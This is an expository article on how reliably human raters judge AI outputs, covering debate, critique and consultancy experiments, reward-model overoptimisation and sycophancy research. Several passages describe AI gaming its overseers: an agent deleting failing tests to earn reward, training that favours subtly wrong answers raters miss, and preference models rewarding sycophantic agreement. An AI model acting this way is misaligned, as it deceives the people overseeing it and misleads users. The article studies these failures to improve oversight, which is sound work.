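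Whether raters identify the real flaw or merely reject the solution matters a good deal for the one-objection rule when someone checks each objection. Suppose a rater rejects 60% of flawed solutions but names the real flaw in only half of those cases. The rater's detection rate on a yes-or-no test would be 60%. A developer who followed up the rater's objections would find the real flaw in only 30% of the flawed solutions, and might well approve another 30% after seeing that the objection was mistaken.

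Recchia and colleagues used the datasets to test AI models as judges, so their results don't give a rate for human raters. Their work also shows how much effort a trustworthy answer key takes. Experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical items as reliable, meaning that the question and its options were unambiguous. If researchers had scored raters on all 319, some answers marked wrong could have been reasonable responses to bad questions.

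### When the producer can argue back

The raters described so far read a finished text, but a chatbot can also respond to a reader's doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive such conversations are, using models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, mostly with an AI model or a human persuader. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

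Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

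The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or invented something.

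These results are not error rates for a panel. A policy proposal has no known answer, and someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has not made an error. The participants' task was to give their opinions, not to look for mistakes as raters do. The models also had instructions to persuade, unlike a model answering an ordinary question. An automated system decided which claims were accurate, and its mistakes may have made participants look less perceptive than they were.

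Even so, the experiment is relevant to ratings of how good an answer seems. Participants scored their partners afterwards, and limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Raters who score answers for informativeness may therefore reward false claims as well as true ones.

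Knowing the subject helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This suggests that better-informed raters might be somewhat harder to sway with a large number of claims, but the evidence is indirect because nobody asked these people to find errors.

The number of claims also limits how carefully a rater can check each one. A rater with ten minutes has 50 seconds for each of 12 claims but only 16 seconds for each of 37. A developer could limit the length of the answers that raters see. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limits on length and speed removed the AI's persuasive advantage, but only a test with known answers could show whether shorter answers make raters more accurate.

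## Experiments in which raters get help from AI

An AI that can persuade people of false claims may also be able to show them mistakes they would have missed. Researchers have tested several ways of giving raters this kind of help. They call the field scalable oversight, because the aim is for people to go on judging AI work reliably when it becomes too hard to judge unaided. Most of the experiments use one of three methods:

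- In a critique, an AI lists the faults it claims to have found in an output. The rater checks each one, looks for others and then gives a verdict. This should lower the false positive rate, since a fault is often easier to confirm than to find, but invented faults may lead the rater to reject correct work.
- In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer, and the rater can usually question it before deciding. The rater gets some of the AI's knowledge but hears only one side. Accuracy should therefore rise when the AI is right and may fall when it is wrong.
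- In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the rater picks one. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the rater only has to settle the points on which they clash. This should raise accuracy as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Debate resembles the interactive proofs described earlier, except that the rater weighs arguments instead of running a check with a known error rate.

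### Critiques find more faults, and invent some

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave labelers AI critiques of summaries. With these, labelers reported more faults of every severity, though minor faults increased the most. They took about as long as they did without critiques and gave the summaries lower ratings. Most of the faults they reported drew on an AI critique, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The AI had been trained on critiques by the same pool of labelers, so it mainly helped them be more careful.

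We would expect lower ratings both from raters who noticed more real faults and from raters who believed every complaint. Telling these apart requires known answers, or at least someone to check the complaints.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Human evaluators also found that the AI caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code.

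The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is encouraging for the one-objection rule with checking, because the AI raises more objections and people discard some of the false ones.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Early experiments on debate were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a long text to argue for the right answer to a question about it and for a wrong one. Reading both arguments did not help judges who had not read the full text. The researchers then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges did about as well without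 the arguments as with them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) got a better result with judges who could not see the text at all. The experiment used science fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection of reading questions also used in Wen's experiment. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so judges knew they were verbatim. Judges could ask questions and end the debate whenever they liked, but each extra round carried a small penalty for them.

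For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies in which one person argued for an answer assigned at random, with twice the length limit. They also repeated both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. In all, they collected 413 debates and consultancies.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the software used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In the main test, these judges worked through 47 questions each and made 953 judgements in total.

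| Experiment | Who argued | Judges' accuracy, consultancy | Judges' accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

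Debate made no difference with GPT-4 because the model argued too poorly. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and often repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one.

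Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of AI judges, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. This is the best evidence here that debate could keep working as AI improves, though they warn that the result may not hold for deceptive models.

Human judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy in these debates. When Khan and colleagues dropped every judgement made with less than 75% confidence, accuracy on the remaining 65% of questions was 94%. But Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% confident in a human debate were right only 88% of the time. Letting unsure raters abstain would therefore have raised accuracy on the questions that remained, but it would not have removed the confident mistakes.

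### Who could see the text

Judges in Khan's experiment who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Hearing one advocate who could quote the story (consultancy) raised this to 78%, and adding an opponent (debate) raised it to 88%. The single advocate therefore accounted for 18 of the 28 points gained.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of debate's gains come from revealing evidence to judges rather than from better checking. They cite the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues as evidence that debate helps less when judges can see the passage. A well-chosen quotation is very informative to a judge who cannot see the passage, but a judge who can see it may have already found the same sentence. The studies also differed in formats, tasks and judges, so Elasky and colleagues do not try to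 reconcile them fully.

Khan and colleagues expect that their result also depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing. The model that Wen and colleagues trained did invent evidence for its answers.

The judges in the hidden-story experiments could not read the whole story. Someone rating a program or a proof can usually see all of it but has difficulty understanding it. A quotation checker can confirm that line 40 says what a debater claims, but not that line 40 is correct. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an opponent makes it harder for a debater to hide information, but weaker evidence about work that raters cannot understand.

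### Why it matters how often the consultant is wrong

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the consultants the wrong answer to argue for half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Someone who always believes such a consultant will be right 50% of the time, so any higher accuracy has to come from telling good arguments from bad ones.

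In open consultancy, the AI chooses its own answer, as an ordinary chatbot does, and may be right far more often than an AI that is assigned one. Open consultancy is much harder to improve on, because a rater can reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

The human consultancies show how different the two tests are. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest consultants, which implies about 88% with honest ones if the two kinds were equally common. If the judges kept those rates with a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 85% of the time, whereas always agreeing with the consultant would make them right 90% of the time. At these rates, always agreeing is better whenever the consultant is right more than about 83% of the time. This is the earlier problem of overruling a producer who is usually right, except that the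 producer now also advises the rater.

Raters using a method can therefore do better than raters advised by a consultant that is wrong half the time, yet worse than if they had simply accepted a good model's answers. But always accepting the model's answers catches none of its errors and gives no protection if the model becomes less reliable. Developers need both comparisons, since the one with the consultant measures how well raters resist deception and the one with simple acceptance measures whether raters add anything.

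### People checking an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments of the second kind and re-examined a well-known result from Bowman and colleagues (2022). Bowman's team had found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone, and thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

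The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for the factual questions, which came from a multiple-choice test called MMLU. People may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. In the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues report that people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

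A person who defers to a model only on questions they can't answer can score higher than either would alone, even if nobody checks the model's answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. The person alone scores 55% and the model 70%. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, which is when oversight would be most needed.

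The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because people probably also wrote more messages when a question was hard, which would produce the same pattern however they used the replies. The strategy also doesn't explain the gains on Bowman's other task, which used long fictional stories. Nobody could know those answers in advance, and the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy on that task.

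#### Chatting with the model

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through the research site Prolific and chose questions these participants were unlikely to be able to answer. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. The model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

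People were right about 55% of the time before the conversation. Afterward, those who had not seen the opposing arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Those who had seen them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model or from the first group. The opposing arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. A bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

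In 72 cases, someone reached the right answer even though the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from several of them. People could thus sometimes check the model, but this would be harder if its false answers were consistent.

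#### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and outside evidence. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. Experts had written or verified the correct answers. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read a fixed answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half the participants also received six AI-written suggestions of things to look up.

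Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggestions did worse than those without them. This was not true of the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and earned a bonus for each correct answer. A participant who agreed with GPT-4 on every question would have been right 75% of the time.

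The suggestions were not very good. Experts thought that only 39% of those attached to GPT-4's 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that mediocre guidance doesn't help, but it doesn't show whether good guidance would.

Perhaps most worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Participants often checked parts of the AI's answer and, if they found no contradiction, took that as proof. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

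Some of that reasoning is sound. If research exposes half of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, a participant who starts at 75% confidence and finds nothing wrong should end at 86%, although this will sometimes mean being more confident in an error. But in the other half of the wrong cases, confidence should drop sharply, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall, whereas in the experiment it rose. Participants still moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not agreeing blindly.

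Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the assisted groups, but their results varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that the AI held back the best raters, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the possibility would be worth testing.

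Neither experiment showed an overall advantage over simply giving people the answers of a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any method had beaten open consultancy. Their tests covered only simple methods and two-choice questions, and did not include debates with several rounds.

### Debate about code and logic, with AI judges

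Elasky's study did use open consultancy as its comparison, and the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. But all of its judges were AI models, so it doesn't measure how accurately people judge. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. Three pairings worked on 976 programming problems, and two worked on 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

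Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. One of the gains fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected correct solutions about as often as without debate.

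In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this generator-verifier gap did not predict where debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes an example of each outcome. One program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. Its limit for rejecting totals as too small was set too low. Working alone, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points needs a total of at least 5, so a total of 3 was impossible, but the program accepted it. The judge worked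 through this case and changed its verdict.

In the other example, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The objection was easy to check, but the judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, verdicts based on only the opening statements matched verdicts based on the whole debate 94–99% of the time, so most of the benefit of debate came from one good critique. The study had only five pairings, and debate worked in the three most capable, so the results can't separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the models' general ability.

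### One assistant for the whole panel

In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within about 3 points of the critic. This clearly helps a single weak judge. But if every member of a panel sees the same critic's opinions and comes to score about as well as the critic, they may all make its mistakes.

Suppose each rater is independently right 60% of the time and an assistant is right 75% of the time. As in the opinion-leader model, each rater adopts the assistant's answer with probability one half and otherwise judges alone. The last row assumes that every rater has a different assistant and that the assistants' errors are unrelated.

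| | One rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 60% | 75% | about 98% |
| Same assistant for everyone | 67.5% | 76% | 75% |
| A different assistant for each rater | 67.5% | 89% | over 99% |

The shared assistant makes one rater noticeably better, barely changes a panel of 11 and makes a panel of 101 much worse. If all raters always followed it, they would each be right 75% of the time, but the panel would effectively have one vote. A developer who tested the assistant on individual raters would see only the improvement in the first column. The last row is optimistic, since Kohli found that AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

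Sharing an assistant does less harm when raters can check what it tells them. If the assistant finds an input that crashes a program, all 11 raters can run the program on that input, and they should then agree. Sharing is riskier when the assistant misses a fault, because raters who have a list of suspected faults may stop looking for others.

The results described here include how accurate assisted raters were, but not how often raters with the same assistant were wrong on the same items. The closest evidence comes from Recchia's second experiment, in which all 106 participants saw the same 48 AI answers. If each participant had an independent 26% chance of error on every question, their scores would have a spread (standard deviation) of about 6 percentage points by chance. The spread was only 4 points in the group without research suggestions, which hints that participants were getting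 the same questions wrong. But some questions may have been hard for everyone, and the spread was 6 points in the group with suggestions, so these figures don't show what effect seeing the same AI answers had.

Researchers could run a direct test by randomly assigning raters to work alone, with one shared assistant or with different assistants, and having them all judge the same items with known answers. They would then compare the groups on individual accuracy and on the correlation between raters' errors. Until someone does this, developers could at least record each rater's verdict before showing any AI advice, which would preserve the independent votes and show how many the advice changed.

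## What a model learns from its raters' mistakes

Developers who use RLHF fit a reward model to thousands of raters' verdicts, often with only one vote for each pair of answers. A single vote leaves no majority to correct a rater's mistake, but the reward model can have a similar corrective effect because it scores every answer with the same parameters.

Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one answer with working citations and one without, and a different rater judges each pair. If 600 raters choose the answer with citations, the best-fitting reward model scores citations higher in all 1,000 pairs, including the 400 where the rater voted the other way. The Bradley–Terry formula, turned round, determines how much higher. If *P* is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, A's lead is

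$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With *P* = 0.6, citations add 0.405 points to the reward model's score. Training the reward model in effect takes a majority vote across items instead of within a single item.

### Random slips and a taste for length

Suppose careful raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time, which gives correct answers a lead of 1.39 points. If raters also reverse a share *e* of their votes at random, perhaps by pressing the wrong key, the new probability *P*′ satisfies

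$$P'-0.5=(1-2e)(P-0.5).$$

As long as *e* is below one half, *P*′ stays on the same side of 50% as *P*. With 30% of votes reversed, raters still choose the correct answer 62% of the time, though its lead shrinks to 0.49 points. More data can overcome these slips, but the developer needs about nine times as many votes to be equally sure which answer is ahead.

Suppose the raters never slip, but find longer answers more convincing, as if length were worth 2 points. A correct answer then leads by 3.39 points if it is the longer one and trails by 0.61 if it is the shorter one. Suppose also, as in the table, that the correct answer is longer in half of the pairs.

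| | Raters who slip at random | Raters who favour length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rater is right when the correct answer is longer | 62% | 97% |
| Rater is right when the correct answer is shorter | 62% | 35% |
| Rater is right overall | 62% | 66% |
| Reward model scores the correct answer higher | 100% | 50% |

The raters who favour longer answers score slightly better on a test with known answers, but a reward model trained on their ratings does no better than chance. Collecting more votes would only measure their bias more precisely. The same calculation applies to raters who favour confident or flattering answers.

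The last row is an ideal case, with unlimited votes and a reward model that can recognise correct answers, but experiments support the part about random errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and fitted smaller ones to as many as 300,000 of its choices. In one version, random errors changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on close calls. The smaller models' best achievable results still improved with more comparisons, along roughly the same curve as without the errors.

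### Chess models that outplay the players they imitate

A model can also average out mistakes when it imitates people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

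They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as it predicts the human players would, including blunders. At 0.001, it nearly always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which amounts to a vote among the players. If 30% of players would find the best move in some position and the rest would be spread across ten different blunders, the best move wins the vote. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

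The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' games were too similar to one another, and their measurements of the variety of moves fit this explanation. They also stress that removing errors is different from finding solutions that no human expert could find, and they offer no evidence of the latter.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with invented facts. Each of 100 simulated experts knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the rest were spread across different wrong ones.

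As Abreu and colleagues point out, real non-experts often share misconceptions, and when they do, a vote fails. A model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model was nearly perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. People who write online can choose their subjects, but paid raters usually judge whatever comes next. This is a reason to match items to raters' expertise and let raters skip items outside it.

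### Strong models with weak teachers

A model may also surpass its raters because it already knows more than they do and needs their labels only to learn what they want. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in the place of the human raters:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels, which made it a useful but fallible supervisor.
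2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done.

They measure how much of the gap between the supervisor and the well-taught copy the student recovers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the well-taught copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

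On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. The method worked worst on the third task, which was the closest to RLHF. Students had to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, as a reward model does, and they recovered only about 10% of the gap.

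When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes, even within its first pass through the labels. Rewarding the student for staying confident when it disagreed with a label reduced this decline. On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the reward raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did not help everywhere. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically, finding that the main limits are the supervisor's quality and the student's tendency to fit the supervisor's labels too closely.

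Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human raters. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so human mistakes could be easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes were for these students.

### Why the errors that remain are the ones raters miss

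So far the model has only learned from a fixed set of judgements. RLHF then trains it to produce whatever scores well, which changes the mistakes raters see.

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 40% are obviously wrong and 10% are subtly wrong. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the subtly wrong ones, which look slightly better than the correct ones because nothing in them is awkward. In each round, the developer keeps the approved answers and trains the model to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as among those answers.

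| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 59% | 27% |
| 1 | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 91% |
| 10 | 74% | 91% | 95% |
| 30 | 50% | 93% | 95% |
| 50 | 25% | 94% | 95% |

The first two rounds help a lot because they remove the obvious errors. After that, the model slowly gets worse while its approval rate keeps rising. The raters' false positive rate goes from 27% to 95%, although their judgement hasn't changed. If a developer measured that rate only before training, the figure would be out of date after one round.

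Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in experiments. Like Aouad and colleagues, they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices and then optimised a language model against these, either by reinforcement learning or by having it write *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The smaller reward model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, it followed

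$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *d* measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores.

This experiment had no mistaken labels, so the fall came entirely from the reward model's imperfect imitation of its raters. Human raters would add their own mistakes. More comparisons can help the reward model match its raters more closely, but they can't make the raters more accurate.

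Simple random noise in the scores would not explain the fall either. If a score were true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves, then picking outputs with higher scores would always raise quality on average, though by less than the increase in score. If quality and noise varied equally, each extra point of score would bring an average of half a point of quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must not fit these assumptions, or that something else is wrong with the reward model's scores.

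Stopping optimisation early is an obvious remedy, but it requires knowing when to stop. Aouad and colleagues calculate that the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who collects ten times as much data can safely optimise only a little more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar pattern in methods that drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem in those methods, and may have made it worse.

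### Well-written agreement with a false belief

Researchers have found a bias towards sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, in real preference data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or polite. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. But a reward model trained on thousands of single votes learns a small preference if it is consistent.

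Sharma and colleagues also tested whether panels could resist persuasive falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. Five crowd workers without internet access then compared it with an answer that corrected the user and explained why. Both the individual workers and their majority vote usually favored the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. As far as anyone knew, the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so those who chose a false answer did so because it was convincing rather than flattering.

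The preference model used to train Claude 2 was trained partly on human choices. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions.

Training had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before it began. In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and used the preference model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. This made the selected answers more truthful on average, because the preference model, which reflects raters' preferences, tends to score truthful answers higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, where people are most likely to need correcting, about 75% of the selected answers were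 still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth.

### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can also reward the wrong thing without misjudging anything they see. Suppose an AI agent is asked to repair a program, and raters see only whether the program's tests pass at the end. An honest repair succeeds 70% of the time. If the agent instead deletes the failing tests, the remaining tests always pass. From experience with honest agents, raters believe that a program whose tests pass has a 90% chance of having been repaired, so they score it 0.9. They score a failure 0.

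An honest attempt then earns 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on average, while deleting the tests earns 0.9, so training favours deletion. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The raters' belief was reasonable when they formed it, but it becomes false as the agent changes. If they find out and lower their scores for passing tests, honest repairs lose reward too.

In a milder version, an agent spends effort making good work visible. If raters give higher marks to agents that write long progress reports, training may produce better reports and fewer repairs, even if every report is true.

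Showing a single rater which files the agent changed would help, whereas adding raters who see the same screen wouldn't, because they all lack the same information. Christiano's team similarly drew white lines in the scene to reveal that the robot only appeared to grasp an object.

### Which errors average out

A model learns its raters' mistakes when those mistakes depend on something the model can vary in its answers. If raters err more often when an answer is longer, smoother or harder to inspect, the model can earn a higher score by changing that property, and training will reinforce the change. If the mistakes are random with respect to everything the model can vary, and the raters do better than chance, enough votes will cancel them out and training won't reinforce them.

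Burns and colleagues tested this directly by training student models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. The students became substantially more accurate than their labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly improved on the supervisor when they could easily reproduce its mistakes.

A consistent bias can still count as random in this sense. Raters who favour whichever answer appears on the left do no lasting harm if the software shuffles the positions, because position then doesn't depend on what the answer says. Raters who grow lenient late in the day are harmless too if items arrive in random order. Shuffling can't remove a preference for longer answers, because length is a property of the answer itself. A developer can look for such preferences by checking, on items with known answers, whether raters' error rates change with an answer's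 length, confidence or agreement with the user. This check covers only the properties someone thought to measure, and the developer has to repeat it on the trained model's outputs, since training may have made a previously rare property common.

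## What agreement between raters shows

Testing raters on known answers is expensive, and for many outputs no such answers exist, so researchers often report only how well their raters agree. Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort outputs into categories. For larger panels, numerical scores or incomplete sets of ratings, researchers commonly use Krippendorff's alpha or the intraclass correlation.

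Alpha compares the disagreement between raters on the same output, $D_o$, with the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled all the scores among the outputs, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than you would get by shuffling the scores. Suppose two raters score four outputs from 1 to 7.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
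|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. The raters differ by 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, so the average squared difference is 1.5. The average across all pairs of the eight scores, whichever output they belong to, is 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.5/3.43, or 0.56.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than between raters. The four outputs' average scores are 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 4, which have a variance of 1.5. The two scores for the same output have an average variance of 0.75. Averaging two raters' scores halves that variance to 0.375, and subtracting this from 1.5 leaves a variance of 1.125 between outputs. The simplest version of the intraclass correlation is then 1.125/(1.125 + 0.75), or 0.60.

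Both measures depend on how much the outputs vary. Suppose the raters had instead given the four outputs 4 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 4, and 3 and 5. They would be as far apart on each output as before, but alpha would fall to −0.5 and the intraclass correlation to −0.64, because the outputs' average scores would be almost the same. A low value can therefore come from careless raters or from outputs of similar quality.

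### Agreement without truth, disagreement without error

Raters can agree because the same thing influenced them all. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,200 people whether AI assistants' replies contained certain kinds of misleading language, such as vague qualifiers or true statements that leave out something crucial. Ten people judged each of 30 conversations for each kind, and they barely agreed (alpha ranged from 0.03 to 0.18). In a second study, 300 people read an AI judge's verdict and reasoning before saying whether they agreed with it. Between 89% and 96% agreed, depending on the kind of language, and the majority sided with the AI every time.

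The AI's reasoning may have helped people see real faults they had missed. But people may also have deferred to the AI, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing its verdict first probably influenced participants. The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing some participants equally fluent reasoning for the opposite verdict. Without such a test, the second study shows that people found the AI's judgements acceptable, but it doesn't establish whether those judgements were correct.

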